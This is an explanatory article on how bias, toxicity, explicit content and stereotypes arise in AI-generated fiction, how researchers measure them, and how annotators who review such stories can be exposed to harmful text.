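# Bias, toxicity and harmful content in AI-generated stories, and the checks that protect the people who review them

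## What counts as bias, toxicity or harmful content in a generated story?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fiction on request, including short stories, scripts, fan fiction and role-play. Some of that fiction contains insults, sexual detail, graphic violence or stereotypes of women, foreigners or disabled people, whether or not the user wanted it. Researchers also generate stories by the hundred and recruit people, called annotators, to read and rate them, often for pay. Annotators may encounter harmful text even when their job is to assess plot or style.

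People often use language models for creative work. Shen and Guestrin (2025), in *Societal Impacts Research Requires Benchmarks for Creative Composition Tasks*, compared four earlier counts of what people ask these models for and put the creative share between 28% and 62%. But that share includes cover letters and slogans as well as stories.

### How a story gets written and rated

A user writes a story prompt, which is an instruction asking for fiction. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how probable each possible next token is. Software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, several hundred times for a short story. The choice is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce a different story each time.

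After its first round of training, a model only continues the text it receives, so it might follow a request for a story with a list of more requests. Developers therefore train it again on examples of requests and good responses. This produces an instruction-tuned model, which carries out the request.

A model judge, which is a large language model (LLM) that rates text in place of a person, would spare people from reading the stories, and this works for some purposes. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people and a model judge both labelled 100 stories for attributes such as genre, completeness and fit with the prompt. The judge agreed with the people 89.9% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 91.6% of the time.

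The results differ when stories are judged on quality. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) collected ratings from 115 readers on 200 short stories, half written by people and half by five language models. The readers gave both halves nearly the same average mark for creativity, 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the machine ones. The language model acting as judge gave every machine-written story a 5. Its marks for surprise on the human stories were almost unrelated to the readers' marks.

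Tutone and colleagues tried only one judge, Llama 3.3, which is well behind the best current models, so a newer judge might do better. But their result is consistent with the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), which reports that model judges rank whole story-writing systems much as people do, but that their agreement with people on individual stories is moderate to weak. Researchers therefore still recruit readers, if only to check the model judges. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026), three annotators rated each story continuation on six quality scales for this purpose.

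### Toxicity, representational harm and explicit content

Toxicity means rude, hateful, threatening or sexually aggressive language. Researchers usually measure it with a classifier, a program that scores text. For years the usual choice was Google's Perspective API, which will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Discourse, which makes forum software and offers Perspective as a plug-in, gives the standard definition of toxicity: a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive people out of a discussion.

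That definition comes from comment threads, and it fits fiction awkwardly. Suppose a miller in a story shouts at his brother, "Get out of my village, you useless turnip, before I throw you out," and apologizes on the next page. The line is rude and threatening, but it drives nobody out of a discussion, and a score for the line alone cannot take the apology into account.

Representational harm is harm done by how a group is portrayed or left out. Researchers distinguish it from allocative harm, such as being denied a job, a loan or a service. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) divides the outputs that cause representational harm into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure. Stereotyping treats the members of a group as alike and different from everyone else, and treats some trait as a sign of truly belonging to the group. Demeaning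 also sets a group apart and lowers its standing, but doesn't treat the trait as a sign of belonging.

Suppose every left-handed character in a batch of stories is a brilliant dreamer who cannot hold down a job. This counts as a stereotype even though it is half flattering, because Corvi and colleagues include positive and neutral stereotypes as well as hostile ones. A story can be thoroughly stereotyped in this way and still have a toxicity score near zero, because the description contains no rude words.

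Erasure is harder to define. Corvi and colleagues describe it as language that flattens real differences between groups or denies that a group exists. A narrator who declares left-handedness a myth would qualify, but a hundred stories without a left-handed character might not, because Corvi and colleagues look for particular kinds of utterance rather than how often a group appears across many outputs. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) also notes that this approach defines an act of erasing but leaves readers to guess what erasure itself would be. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with human language.) Any figure for how often generated stories "erase" a group therefore depends heavily on which definition the researchers used.

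Corvi and colleagues also distinguish what a system writes from the effects of that writing, such as reinforcing an existing hierarchy between groups. Counting stereotyped stories measures the writing but does not directly measure its effect on readers.

Explicit content is sexual or fetish material. A honeymoon story that stops at the bedroom door is not explicit, but it would be if it described the sex in physical detail. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, draws the line in much the same place. In the October 27, 2025 edition, one sample request is for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The approved reply keeps the sexual tension and leaves out the graphic detail.

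Unlike a slur, explicit content doesn't necessarily wrong anyone. Many adults want to read it, and the problem is usually that some people come across it without warning. OpenAI's one absolute exception is sexual content involving minors, which its models must never produce, even in fiction.

### Depiction, endorsement and usable information

People often confuse three different complaints about a dark story: that it shows cruelty, that it presents the cruelty approvingly, and that a reader could learn from it how to do harm.

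A story about a locksmith's apprentice who robs an elderly widow depicts cruelty if it shows the theft and its effect on her. If the narrator also treats the widow as an acceptable target and presents the apprentice as someone to imitate, the story endorses the cruelty. A version in which the apprentice opens a real make of lock, in enough detail for a reader to do the same, contains usable information even if it condemns the apprentice on every page.

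Film classifiers make similar distinctions. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), which sets age ratings in the UK, describes them in *Imitable Behaviour*. A film that portrays bullying uncritically will probably get a stricter rating, and one that, taken as a whole, actively promotes illegal behaviour faces cuts or rejection. Classifiers also consider whether a film shows criminal techniques in detail. Even scenes that depict harm without promoting it can earn a higher rating under the BBFC's *Guide to Violence* if they dwell on a victim's suffering, because they are distressing to watch. An annotator reading such a scene is in much the same position as the viewer.

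AI companies have arrived at similar rules. OpenAI's October 2025 text allows erotica and gore in contexts where they are appropriate, including artistic ones. It bars detailed, actionable steps for illicit or harmful activities in any context, including fiction. It allows hateful language about protected groups to be depicted, but not endorsed, in "critical, analytical, or otherwise educational contexts". That list does not name fiction, so it is unclear whether the rule allows a convincing bigot in a serious novel.

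Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, addresses fiction more directly. It says that creative work can have great value and can explore subjects such as abuse, crime or torture. It also says that a story may call for content that could be used for harm, and that some people will use creative work as a shield to get it. It distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know do not express the speaker's own views. A villain's speech is performative, so Claude does not lie by writing it. Whether the speech does harm is a separate question, which Anthropic leaves to judgment.

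Endorsement is the hardest of these to judge from an excerpt. Satire, an unreliable narrator or a late change of heart can reverse the meaning of a page, and only someone who has read the whole story can tell.

### Harm that researchers seek and harm they stumble on

The definitions so far concern the text. In *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022) also considered the circumstances in which people come across it. Their framework classifies harm by its type, whether the researchers went looking for it, and whom it affects.

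Their examples of harmful content include hate speech, misinformation and negative stereotypes. They think the list can never be complete, because new kinds keep appearing and the same words can hurt one reader but not another.

Harmful content is sought when the research studies it directly, as when a team collects abusive posts to train a hate-speech detector. It is unsought when it turns up in work on something else. Kirk and colleagues give language generation as an example of such work, and story evaluation usually belongs in the same category. Tutone and colleagues, for example, drew their story premises at random from a public Reddit forum and asked their readers about eleven qualities, including fluency, originality and surprise, but not about harm.

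Whether harmful content counts as sought or unsought depends on the research design, not on what the user wanted. If a study of suspense uses a forum premise whose author plainly asked for gore, the gore is still unsought for the researchers and their annotators. In a study of how often models write racist stories, the harmful content is sought even if every prompt is innocent.

Kirk and colleagues name three groups that harmful content can affect. The first is people who can suffer because the text portrays them negatively too often or leaves them out entirely. The second is people who handle the text, including those who collect it, the engineers who inspect it and the annotators, whom Kirk and colleagues consider at particular risk. The third is people who read or review the published research. One person can belong to more than one group.

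Kirk and colleagues think people are less prepared for harmful content when they aren't looking for it. A team that collects hate speech will see a lot of it, but everyone involved knows this beforehand and can make arrangements. A team that studies plot twists will probably see far less harmful content, but may not have thought about it at all. No experiment backs this argument, and it leaves open which team ends up worse off, since the first sees much more harmful content. It does explain how a study could have no safeguards without anyone having decided against them.

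Kirk and colleagues wrote the framework's practical advice, and a checklist called HarmCheck, mainly for researchers who seek out harmful content, reasoning that others had already done more to document harmful content that researchers find without looking for it. But that earlier work mostly audited large datasets scraped from the web. Someone rating newly generated stories for suspense is neither seeking out harmful content nor auditing a scraped dataset.

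### One prompt, from request to publication

Suppose a research team wants to compare how well several models build tension. One of its prompts reads: "Write a 400-word story about a travelling salesman who arrives in a remote fishing village where nobody trusts strangers."

This prompt contains no request for harmful content. Others in the same batch might, especially if the team gathered them from the public. Shen and Guestrin had this problem with real users' requests, and they filtered out toxic and adult prompts before reading a sample by hand.

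The model has to fill in whatever the prompt left open, such as the salesman's name and origin, what he sells, and why the villagers dislike him. It does so from patterns in its training text, so it may make the salesman a swindler whose name suggests a particular ethnicity, and the villagers stupid. Because the user didn't ask for any of this, Anthropic calls it uninstructed output, and generally holds it to a higher standard than output someone explicitly asked for.

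Suppose the finished story shows the villagers jeering at the salesman and then beating him, at greater length than the plot needs. The story depicts cruelty, but whether it also endorses cruelty depends on the last paragraph.

Before annotators see the story, the team may run a pre-annotation check, which is any review or filtering of the generated text. An automatic filter might flag the jeering but miss the ethnic stereotype, which contains no foul language. A stricter filter might remove every story with a beating in it, and the team would then be rating a tamer set of stories than the models write. If a colleague reads the stories instead, that colleague has to read the beating before the annotators do.

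The annotators, who have agreed to score tension from 1 to 5, read the story next. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* uses three annotators per story, and in a setup like that, three people read any harmful content the check missed. One of them may share the salesman's background and so also belong to the group the story portrays.

Finally, the team publishes a paper, which may quote the beating to illustrate a high tension score. Reviewers and readers then see it too, which is why Kirk and colleagues want a content warning at least a page before any such example. The team may also release the full set of stories for others to reuse, as Tutone and colleagues did. People who don't know what the prompt asked for can then come across the swindling salesman.

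## Why does fiction carry risks that other generated text does not?

In the story about the travelling salesman, the model added a beating that nobody had asked for. A model that shortens an email or explains a tax form has few occasions to do that. Fiction differs because plots need conflict, prompts leave most details open, models learn partly from novels and amateur stories, stories can be long, and some writing systems deliberately search for the most gripping idea. Researchers have measured parts of this, but other parts are reasonable guesses. Current models tend to write gentle, cheerful stories, which is evidence against some of these guesses.

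### Plots need conflict

A threat would plainly be a fault in a recipe, but it may be what makes a thriller work. *Agents' Room* (Huot, Amplayo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that divides story writing among several language models. The first model defines the central conflict, others then work out the characters, setting and plot, and five more write the story in sections, from opening to resolution. In the paper's example of a conflict, a boy has to fight the evil wizard who killed his parents, so the plan includes two murders before the boy has been given a personality.

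Human fiction is often tense too. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to label the main emotion in each sentence of human-written stories. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together accounted for about 41% of sentences in short stories from *The New Yorker*, 26.5% in stories from writing workshops and 23.2% in stories from a free self-publishing website. Most of those sentences would upset nobody, since conflict includes such things as a quarrel over a will. But a model trained to avoid all hostility would be unable to write much ordinary fiction.

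Even children's stories contain some toxic language. In *Trustworthiness of Children Stories Generated by Large Language Models*, Bhandari and Brennan (2023) ran 132 human-written children's stories through Detoxify, a classifier that scores toxicity from 0 to 1. Stories published after 2000 still had some toxic sentences, often because the plot called for a threat or an insult. Unlike the older folktales and fairy tales, these recent stories had no hatred aimed at particular groups, though there were only ten recent stories.

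These measurements show that hostility is normal in fiction. They do not cover how often a model writes a crueller scene than its plot needs.

### The model fills in what the prompt leaves out

Like the prompt about the travelling salesman, a prompt for a story about a ship's captain usually leaves the main character's name, sex, age and home town open.

Even a character's name can indicate region, gender, ethnic group and class, according to the literary scholar Catherine Gallagher, whom Roland and So (2026) cite in *Generative AI & Fictionality*.

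The software that selects each word can exaggerate a skew in the model's probabilities. Its temperature setting controls how strongly it favours likely words. At a temperature of 1, it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

As an illustration, suppose the model gives "he" a 70% chance and "she" a 30% chance when it first refers to the captain. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares both numbers:

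0.7² = 0.49 and 0.3² = 0.09

0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84

The captain is now a man in about 84% of stories and a woman in 16%. A temperature of 2 would instead narrow the split to about 60/40.

Another common setting, nucleus sampling, removes unlikely words. The software keeps only the most likely words, up to the point where their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. DeLucia, Mueller and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation*, asked people to rate stories that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote at different thresholds. Stories written at 0.7 were rated best on everything except interestingness, where 0.9 did better. In the captain example, "he" alone reaches the 0.7 threshold, so every captain would be a man.

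But learned frequencies and sampling settings don't explain everything. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models available in April 2026 five nearly identical requests, such as "Tell me a story", and collected 1,000 stories for each request from each model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. More than half contained "lighthouse", and 26.5% had a character called Elias. That name appeared about 900 times as often per million words as it does in contemporary novels.

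A low temperature can't produce that result from novelists' habits, because it favours whatever is already common, and Elias is a rare name in novels. Hamilton and Mimno looked for the cause in the public training data of OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. They focused on post-training, the stage that produces an instruction-tuned model. "Elias" appeared 2.7 times per million words in novels, 52.7 times in the post-training stories and 2,428 times in the stories the models wrote. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 words.

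Hamilton and Mimno suspect that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, and so toward a small set of safe stories, but they leave testing this to later work. Whatever the cause, a model can turn a rare detail, such as a lighthouse keeper, into its usual choice. That example is harmless, but if the same happened with the nationality of thieves or the sex of nurses, the stereotypes in the stories could be much stronger than those in the training text. Studies of demographic bias test for such patterns directly.

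### Models learn from fiction that nobody has fully checked

Today's kind of language model has been trained on novels from the start. Roland and So report that OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT were trained on BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 novels that includes plenty of romance and fantasy. They also cite the writer Alex Reisner, who found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training set of Meta's LLaMA were fiction. Romance novels are a particular concern because they nearly always portray men and women in stereotyped ways.

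Fiction is a large part of the books that models learn from, but not of their training text as a whole, because it is a much smaller share of the web pages. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted a large web corpus by type of writing and classed only 1.9% of it as creative. The share depends on how developers choose their pages. One widely used filter raises it to 5.4%, and another lowers it to 1.3%.

Models can also learn storytelling from text that isn't fiction. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) scored web text for focalization, the telling of events from a particular point of view. Personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections scored high, as did creative writing.

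Researchers train models on some story collections that have had little inspection. WritingPrompts contains about 270,000 training examples from a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and others write the stories. DeLucia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on it. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had examined the collection for hate speech or gender bias, and they told anyone planning to turn such a model into a writing tool to look into both problems first. The code they released had no filter for offensive stories.

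Newer collections also contain adult material. About three-quarters of OLMo 3's post-training stories come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, or from datasets based on it. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) classed 43.5% of WildChat's English story prompts as explicit, compared with 8.5% of its English prompts overall. Hamilton and Mimno read some of OLMo 3's post-training stories and were surprised to find adult content and crude humour, because OLMo 3 doesn't usually write that way.

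The weak step in this argument is the link from training text to output. Harmful fiction in the training text is well documented, but models don't reliably reproduce it. In the clearest test of cause and effect, Roland and So compared a version of BERT trained only on Wikipedia with one trained on Wikipedia and novels, and found that the novels significantly changed how the model produces characters. This shows that fiction affects a model, but not that it makes the model more offensive. BERT is also an old model that fills in missing words and doesn't write whole stories.

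### A longer story has more chances to go wrong

Imagine that every passage of a story has a 0.5% chance of containing something harmful, and that each passage is independent of the others. The chance that a story of 40 passages contains at least one is:

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.18

A risk of one in 200 for each paragraph becomes a risk of nearly one in five for the whole story. The one in 200 figure is made up, but any small risk grows in the same way when it repeats.

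Passages in a generated story aren't independent, because the model generates each one from the text before it. In Huot and colleagues' system, each model that writes a section is given the plan and the earlier sections, so a cruel opening can lead to a cruel middle. Bhandari and Brennan found a related effect when they had two models continue old folktales. The longer the excerpt, the more toxic the continuation was.

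The result changes considerably if harmful passages cluster in a few stories. Suppose the average risk is still 0.5% per passage, but all of it falls on one story in 20, where each passage has a 10% chance of being harmful. Then only about 5% of 40-passage stories contain any harmful text, instead of the 18% expected if the risk were spread evenly, but those stories contain about four harmful passages each. An annotator would encounter harmful stories less often but probably find each one more upsetting, and a spot check of a few opening paragraphs could easily miss the harmful text.

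The effect of length is therefore a plausible inference from arithmetic. Its size depends on the risk per passage, which would have to be measured for each model and each kind of story.

### Some systems search for the most gripping plot

A single request produces one story, so the user has no alternatives to choose from. Some newer systems generate many ideas, score them and develop the ones that score best. *StorySpark* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to story premises, the short summaries from which a writer or a model can develop a full story.

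StorySpark builds a premise in five steps: background, main character, central event, ending and twist. At each step, a language model proposes several options, and a model judge scores each one for fascination, completeness and originality in the context of the premise so far. The system then rewrites some options using the judge's comments, merges others, scores the results, and carries the best ones to the next step.

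With the default settings, the system scores about 1,600 options for every 288 finished premises on a theme. None of the three scores measures harm, so a premise loses no points for a lurid murder and may gain some for fascination. The system also favours options that no rival matches on all three scores at once, so a high fascination score alone can be enough to keep an option.

Yang and colleagues warn that premises may inherit stereotypes, unsafe associations and sensational patterns from the underlying model, and that the search may amplify them if the judge scores them highly. They recommend human review and content moderation, but they did not measure whether this amplification happens.

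One result makes it a little less likely that StorySpark's search favours sensational plots. Four people rated 20 premises from StorySpark and 20 from MoPS, the earlier system it builds on. They rated StorySpark's premises higher for originality (3.12 out of 5 against 2.66) but slightly lower for fascination (2.70 against 2.90).

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from a simpler method. DeLucia and colleagues wanted GPT-2 to write less generic stories, so they changed how the software scored possible text. The usual score is the probability of the text given the prompt. Theirs also subtracts a penalty for text that would be likely after any prompt:

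score = log p(text | prompt) − λ log p(text)

The number λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. Because both probabilities are expressed as logarithms, subtracting the penalty is the same as dividing the first probability by the second raised to the power λ.

Suppose a bland opening has a 4% chance of following this prompt and a 4% chance of following any prompt, while a gruesome opening has a 3% chance of following this prompt but only a 0.2% chance in general. The bland opening ranks higher under the usual score. With λ at 0.2, the gruesome opening ranks first, because it scores 0.03 / 0.002⁰·² ≈ 0.10 and the bland one scores 0.04 / 0.04⁰·² ≈ 0.08.

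With a small penalty (a λ of 0.1), readers rated the stories higher on every quality, and at 0.2 they found them more interesting still, although less fluent. But as λ rose, DeLucia and colleagues noticed more cursing, violence and jokes about sex, especially at 0.2 and 0.35. They had no firm explanation, but guessed that intense subjects are somewhat less probable than tame ones, which is how the gruesome opening gets chosen in the example above. These were their own impressions of stories from one old model, and they did not count the violent ones. They also thought some users might welcome the change.

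### Stories for children, from harmless prompts

Children's stories are a useful test because the prompts are innocent and most people agree that the results should be too. Bhandari and Brennan ran an early test of this kind in 2023 on three small models that are now far out of date. OPT and LLaMA could only continue text, so the researchers gave them the first sentence, the first 256 tokens or the first 512 tokens of 122 old stories, and collected 3,660 continuations. Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model based on LLaMA, wrote 2,440 stories from four prompt templates. All four templates asked for a children's story. Two included the title of one of the old stories and two gave no title, and one template in each pair asked for a short story.

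Detoxify scored every sentence for general toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and hatred of a group. The continuations by OPT and LLaMA were about as toxic as the old stories they continued. Alpaca's stories were less toxic and mostly resembled modern ones, but it produced a lot of obscene text with both templates that included a title and none with the two that didn't.

Bhandari and Brennan thought the model might have memorized the titles and reproduced patterns linked to them. A classifier could also mark a story about a donkey as obscene, because old tales use words for animals that have since become rude. The templates with titles also gave Alpaca 122 different subjects, while each template without a title repeated the same prompt 610 times. Varied prompts may draw out a wider range of a model's writing. If so, a team that tests one harmless prompt hundreds of times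 will learn little about how the model responds to others.

By 2026 the results looked much better. In *Children's English Reading Story Generation via Supervised Fine-Tuning of Compact LLMs*, Shen, Gilda and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to write stories for children learning to read. Each prompt listed the speech sounds a lesson was meant to practise. In each experiment, every model wrote ten stories for each of 129 lessons, 1,290 in total. Average Detoxify scores were close to zero, and the highest in the main results was 0.06.

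The researchers then read the stories with unusually high scores. They found remarks about a character being too fat, disgusting smells, and unfriendly or threatening animals such as rats. Each set of 1,290 stories contained five or fewer such cases, or at most about 0.4%. But at that rate, someone who read 100 stories would have roughly a one in three chance of seeing at least one.

This is good evidence about toxicity in a narrow setting. The models had learned from stories by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 that were suitable for small children, and they wrote stories for the same lessons they had trained on. One version of the training also rewarded low toxicity scores. Shen and colleagues chose stories with high toxicity scores for closer review, so they could have missed a politely worded stereotype. They still advise against letting children use the models without an adult.

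The pattern is similar outside fiction. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) gave current models prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection that mixes neutral prompts with ones known to provoke toxic text. Most prompts never produced anything toxic, however often the models answered them, but a few did, so one clean result is weak evidence that a prompt is safe.

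### Most generated fiction is mild

The biggest objection to these worries is that current models tend to write cosy stories when prompts give them little direction. The 20,000 stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected are full of clockmakers, bakers, innkeepers and fishermen in an old-fashioned world. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The requests were deliberately simple, although the researchers say they saw similar behaviour with more complex ones.

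Li and colleagues traced the mildness to post-training. They cut off human-written stories partway through and had four successive versions of one OLMo model write the rest. The first version had only learned to continue text, and each later one had gone through another stage of post-training. The later versions wrote more neutral sentences, with less conflict, surprise and curiosity. Their pacing was also more regular. Writers for *The New Yorker* alternate between staying on a subject and jumping to a new one. The unevenness of the models' jumps was 8% below the human level in the first version and 22% below it in the last.

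Other comparisons have found similar results. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) mapped the relationships between characters in science-fiction stories and found that models wrote friendlier relationships and less drama than people did. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) found that stories by leading models become predictable well before they end, while professional fiction stays tense almost to the last line.

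This evidence weakens the argument from conflict. Plots may need conflict, but post-trained models put less of it in their stories than human authors do. In a study that mixes human and machine stories, as Tutone and colleagues' did, the human stories could well be more upsetting to read, so a check that covers only the generated stories may miss the worst passages.

The mildness might not last, because many people consider it a fault. *Spoiler Alert* reports that leading models score 81 to 84 on a popular creative writing benchmark, while collections of human stories, including those from *The New Yorker*, score 44 to 78. None of the benchmark's 22 criteria directly measures tension, so the researchers built a measure that does. If developers train models to score well on tension, the models could produce more of the violence and cursing that DeLucia and colleagues saw when they made GPT-2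 less generic.

Mild stories can also be biased. For example, a model could write a thousand stories about cheerful villages in which every mayor is a man and every stranger turns out to be a thief.

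## What biases appear in generated stories, and how are they measured?

Researchers have found many real patterns like the village's male mayors and thieving strangers. Lucy and Bamman published an early study in 2021, when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the leading model. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that GPT-3 mostly described feminine characters by their appearance and linked masculine characters with power. Later researchers have counted which groups appear in stories and who gets the powerful roles, and have examined how the wording changes when a prompt mentions a daughter instead of a son.

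### Star students and struggling students

For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 short texts in 2023 from five of the leading models of the time: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. They devised 50 everyday scenarios in American classrooms, workplaces and relationships, and wrote two prompts for each. The neutral prompt gave no character power over another. The power-laden prompt paired a stronger character with a weaker one, such as a star student who mentors a struggling student. No prompt mentioned race or gender. Each model answered all 100 prompts 1,000 times.

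Half a million stories were too many for the researchers to read, so they trained ChatGPT 3.5 on 150 hand-labelled examples to pick out each character's name and any words that showed gender, such as "she" or "Mr". In a test on 4,600 stories, about 98% of what it picked out was correct, and it missed 3% or less of the names and gender words.

Race was harder to identify because most characters had only a first name. Shieh and colleagues used Florida's voter records, in which 27 million people state their own race. Of the voters called Maria, 72.3% are Hispanic or Latino, so they counted each Maria in a story as 0.723 of a Hispanic or Latino character. The records have no separate categories for Middle Eastern people or Pacific Islanders, so the researchers estimated those two groups from names on Wikipedia.

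Their first measure compares the stories with the US population:

representation ratio = share of characters in the stories / share of people in the census

In PaLM 2's neutral stories about relationships, 84.1% of characters were white, compared with about 59.3% in the census, a ratio of roughly 1.4. For the other racial groups, the typical ratio was between 0.22 and 0.66. Fewer than 3% of the romantic stories featured a couple other than a man and a woman. Shieh and colleagues call this harm "omission".

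The second measure uses the power-laden prompts:

subordination ratio = group's share of the weaker roles / group's share of the stronger roles

A ratio of 1 means the group is equally common in both roles. The table gives classroom counts for several names, with all five models combined. Each column covers 75,000 stories.

| Name | Student doing well (neutral prompt) | Star student | Struggling student | Struggling / star |
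|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.54 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.57 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 | none |
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 | 0.002 |

Maria was the struggling student in about 18% of the stories and the star in about 0.5%. Claude 2.0 wrote most of the characters named Juan. In a 2025 summary of the study, Shieh and colleagues report that the model made Juan a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once. Amari, a mostly Black name, is an exception, but PaLM 2 wrote all the star students named Amari and used the name repeatedly.

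The largest ratios need some caution because they depend on very small numbers. If Claude had written three star students called Juan instead of one, its ratio would have dropped from 1,380 to 460, even with almost identical stories. The raw counts are more informative, and they also show a large imbalance.

The prompts may also have contributed. The published examples specify "an American star student" or "an American doctor" and give no nationality for the person who needs help. This could lead a model to make the second character foreign. That might explain some of the Juans and Ahmeds, but it doesn't explain Jamal well, since that name is common among Black Americans.

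Finally, Shieh and colleagues read a sample of the stories for stereotypes. They found many white rescuers and many "perpetual foreigners", characters whose troubles are blamed on their background. One story by Claude 2.0 is friendly throughout but still treats Maria, who has just moved from Mexico, as a perpetual foreigner. In it, John patiently tutors her in Spanish, which is her first language.

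### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

A story can also change with its audience. Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, tested this with pairs of prompts for a bedtime story of 100 to 200 words. Each prompt named a narrator, such as a grandfather or a nanny, and the country the family came from. The two prompts in a pair were identical except that one was for a daughter and the other for a son. The researchers used 16 models, 35 countries and 12 narrators, and requested five stories for each combination:

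16 × 35 × 12 × 2 × 5 = 67,200

They discarded refusals, empty outputs and fragments, which left 62,873 stories.

The researchers compared the stories using word lists that psychologists had compiled. One list covers agency (initiative, assertiveness and influence over events), and another covers communion (warmth, cooperation and care for others). A common stereotype assigns agency to men and communion to women. A program counted the words from each list and skipped negated ones, such as "brave" in "not brave".

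Agency words appeared 32.14 times per 1,000 words in the daughters' stories and 34.88 times in the sons'. Communion words went the other way, from 49.33 for daughters to 46.00 for sons. The log-rate ratio expresses each change as the natural logarithm of the sons' rate divided by the daughters' rate:

agency: ln(34.88 / 32.14) ≈ 0.082

communion: ln(46.00 / 49.33) ≈ −0.070

Zero would mean no difference, and a positive number means that the words are more common in stories for sons. The stereotype-alignment measure subtracts the second result from the first:

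0.082 − (−0.070) = 0.152

Raising e (about 2.718) to the power 0.152 converts this score to an ordinary ratio of 1.16, which means the sons' stories have about 16% more agency words for every communion word. The researchers also compared only stories with the same model, country and narrator. This stricter calculation gave nearly the same score, 0.151, with a margin of error of about 0.01 either way.

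This difference is reliable but too small for any parent to notice. On average, a 150-word story for a daughter would contain about 4.8 agency words and 7.4 communion words, and one for a son about 5.2 and 6.9. Career words were 112% more common in stories for sons, but that percentage can mislead because the whole collection contained only 320 of them.

Llama 3.2 1B produced too few usable stories to assess. The other 15 models all leaned in the stereotyped direction, though Mistral 7B's lean was small enough to be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned furthest, with a score of 0.402, or about 49% more agency words per communion word for sons. With all the models combined, the lean appeared for every country and every narrator.

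Models can reach similar combined scores in different ways. GPT-4.1 used about as many agency words for sons as for daughters, but fewer communion words for sons. Gemma 3 12B used more agency words for sons and almost the same number of communion words for both. A developer who saw only the combined score would not know which difference to fix.

Muthukumarana and colleagues also looked for the cause inside one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. They could tell from its internal numbers, with almost perfect accuracy, whether the prompt had mentioned a daughter or a son. But swapping those numbers between the two prompts changed the stories no more reliably than random changes did. They swapped the numbers at only one point in the prompt and in one layer of the model at a time, so the cause could still lie elsewhere.

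### Word counts and human readers

Three people then compared 50 pairs of stories. They rated which story in each pair put more emphasis on agency, communion, ability, family and work, using a five-point scale from "much more" in one story to "much more" in the other.

The reviewers agreed well on the first four qualities, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.758 and 0.797, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Too few stories mentioned work to tell much about agreement on it. All three reviewers were young engineers from the same language community, so a more varied group might have agreed less.

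They agreed less well with the word counts. The correlation, which would be 1 if both methods ranked the pairs identically, was 0.672 for communion but only 0.249 for agency, 0.120 for family and 0.044 for ability. The last three are too weak to distinguish from no relationship in a sample of this size.

Context probably explains much of the gap. "Pia swam out and towed the boat home" shows initiative but may contain no words from an agency list. The program also counts words about every character, so a bold dragon adds to the agency score of a story about a timid boy. Muthukumarana and colleagues therefore treat their main result as a difference in vocabulary, not as proof that boys do more in the stories.

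The model judge, GPT Astra-6, was not a good substitute for the reviewers. It received the same instructions as the reviewers, but its agreement with them was between 0.184 and 0.359, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) look for stereotypes without using a fixed word list. They have a model describe people from different groups, and draw on the linguistic idea that some groups are explicitly labelled while others are treated as the unlabelled default. This method can reveal stereotypes that such lists omit, though it still examines words rather than plots.

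### Characters whose sex or age the prompt leaves open

Finkley and colleagues chose talking animals because the writer usually decides their sex. They gave six models the start of a story in which one of seven animals announces that it must go to the river, farm, kitchen or store, and asked for up to three more sentences. They collected 23,800 stories and used a program to find the pronouns that referred to the animal.

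The animal was masculine in 40.6% of stories and feminine in 2.2%. In the rest, the model wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name. When models gave the animal a sex, they made it masculine about 95% of the time. Only 8 of the 3,400 bears were female.

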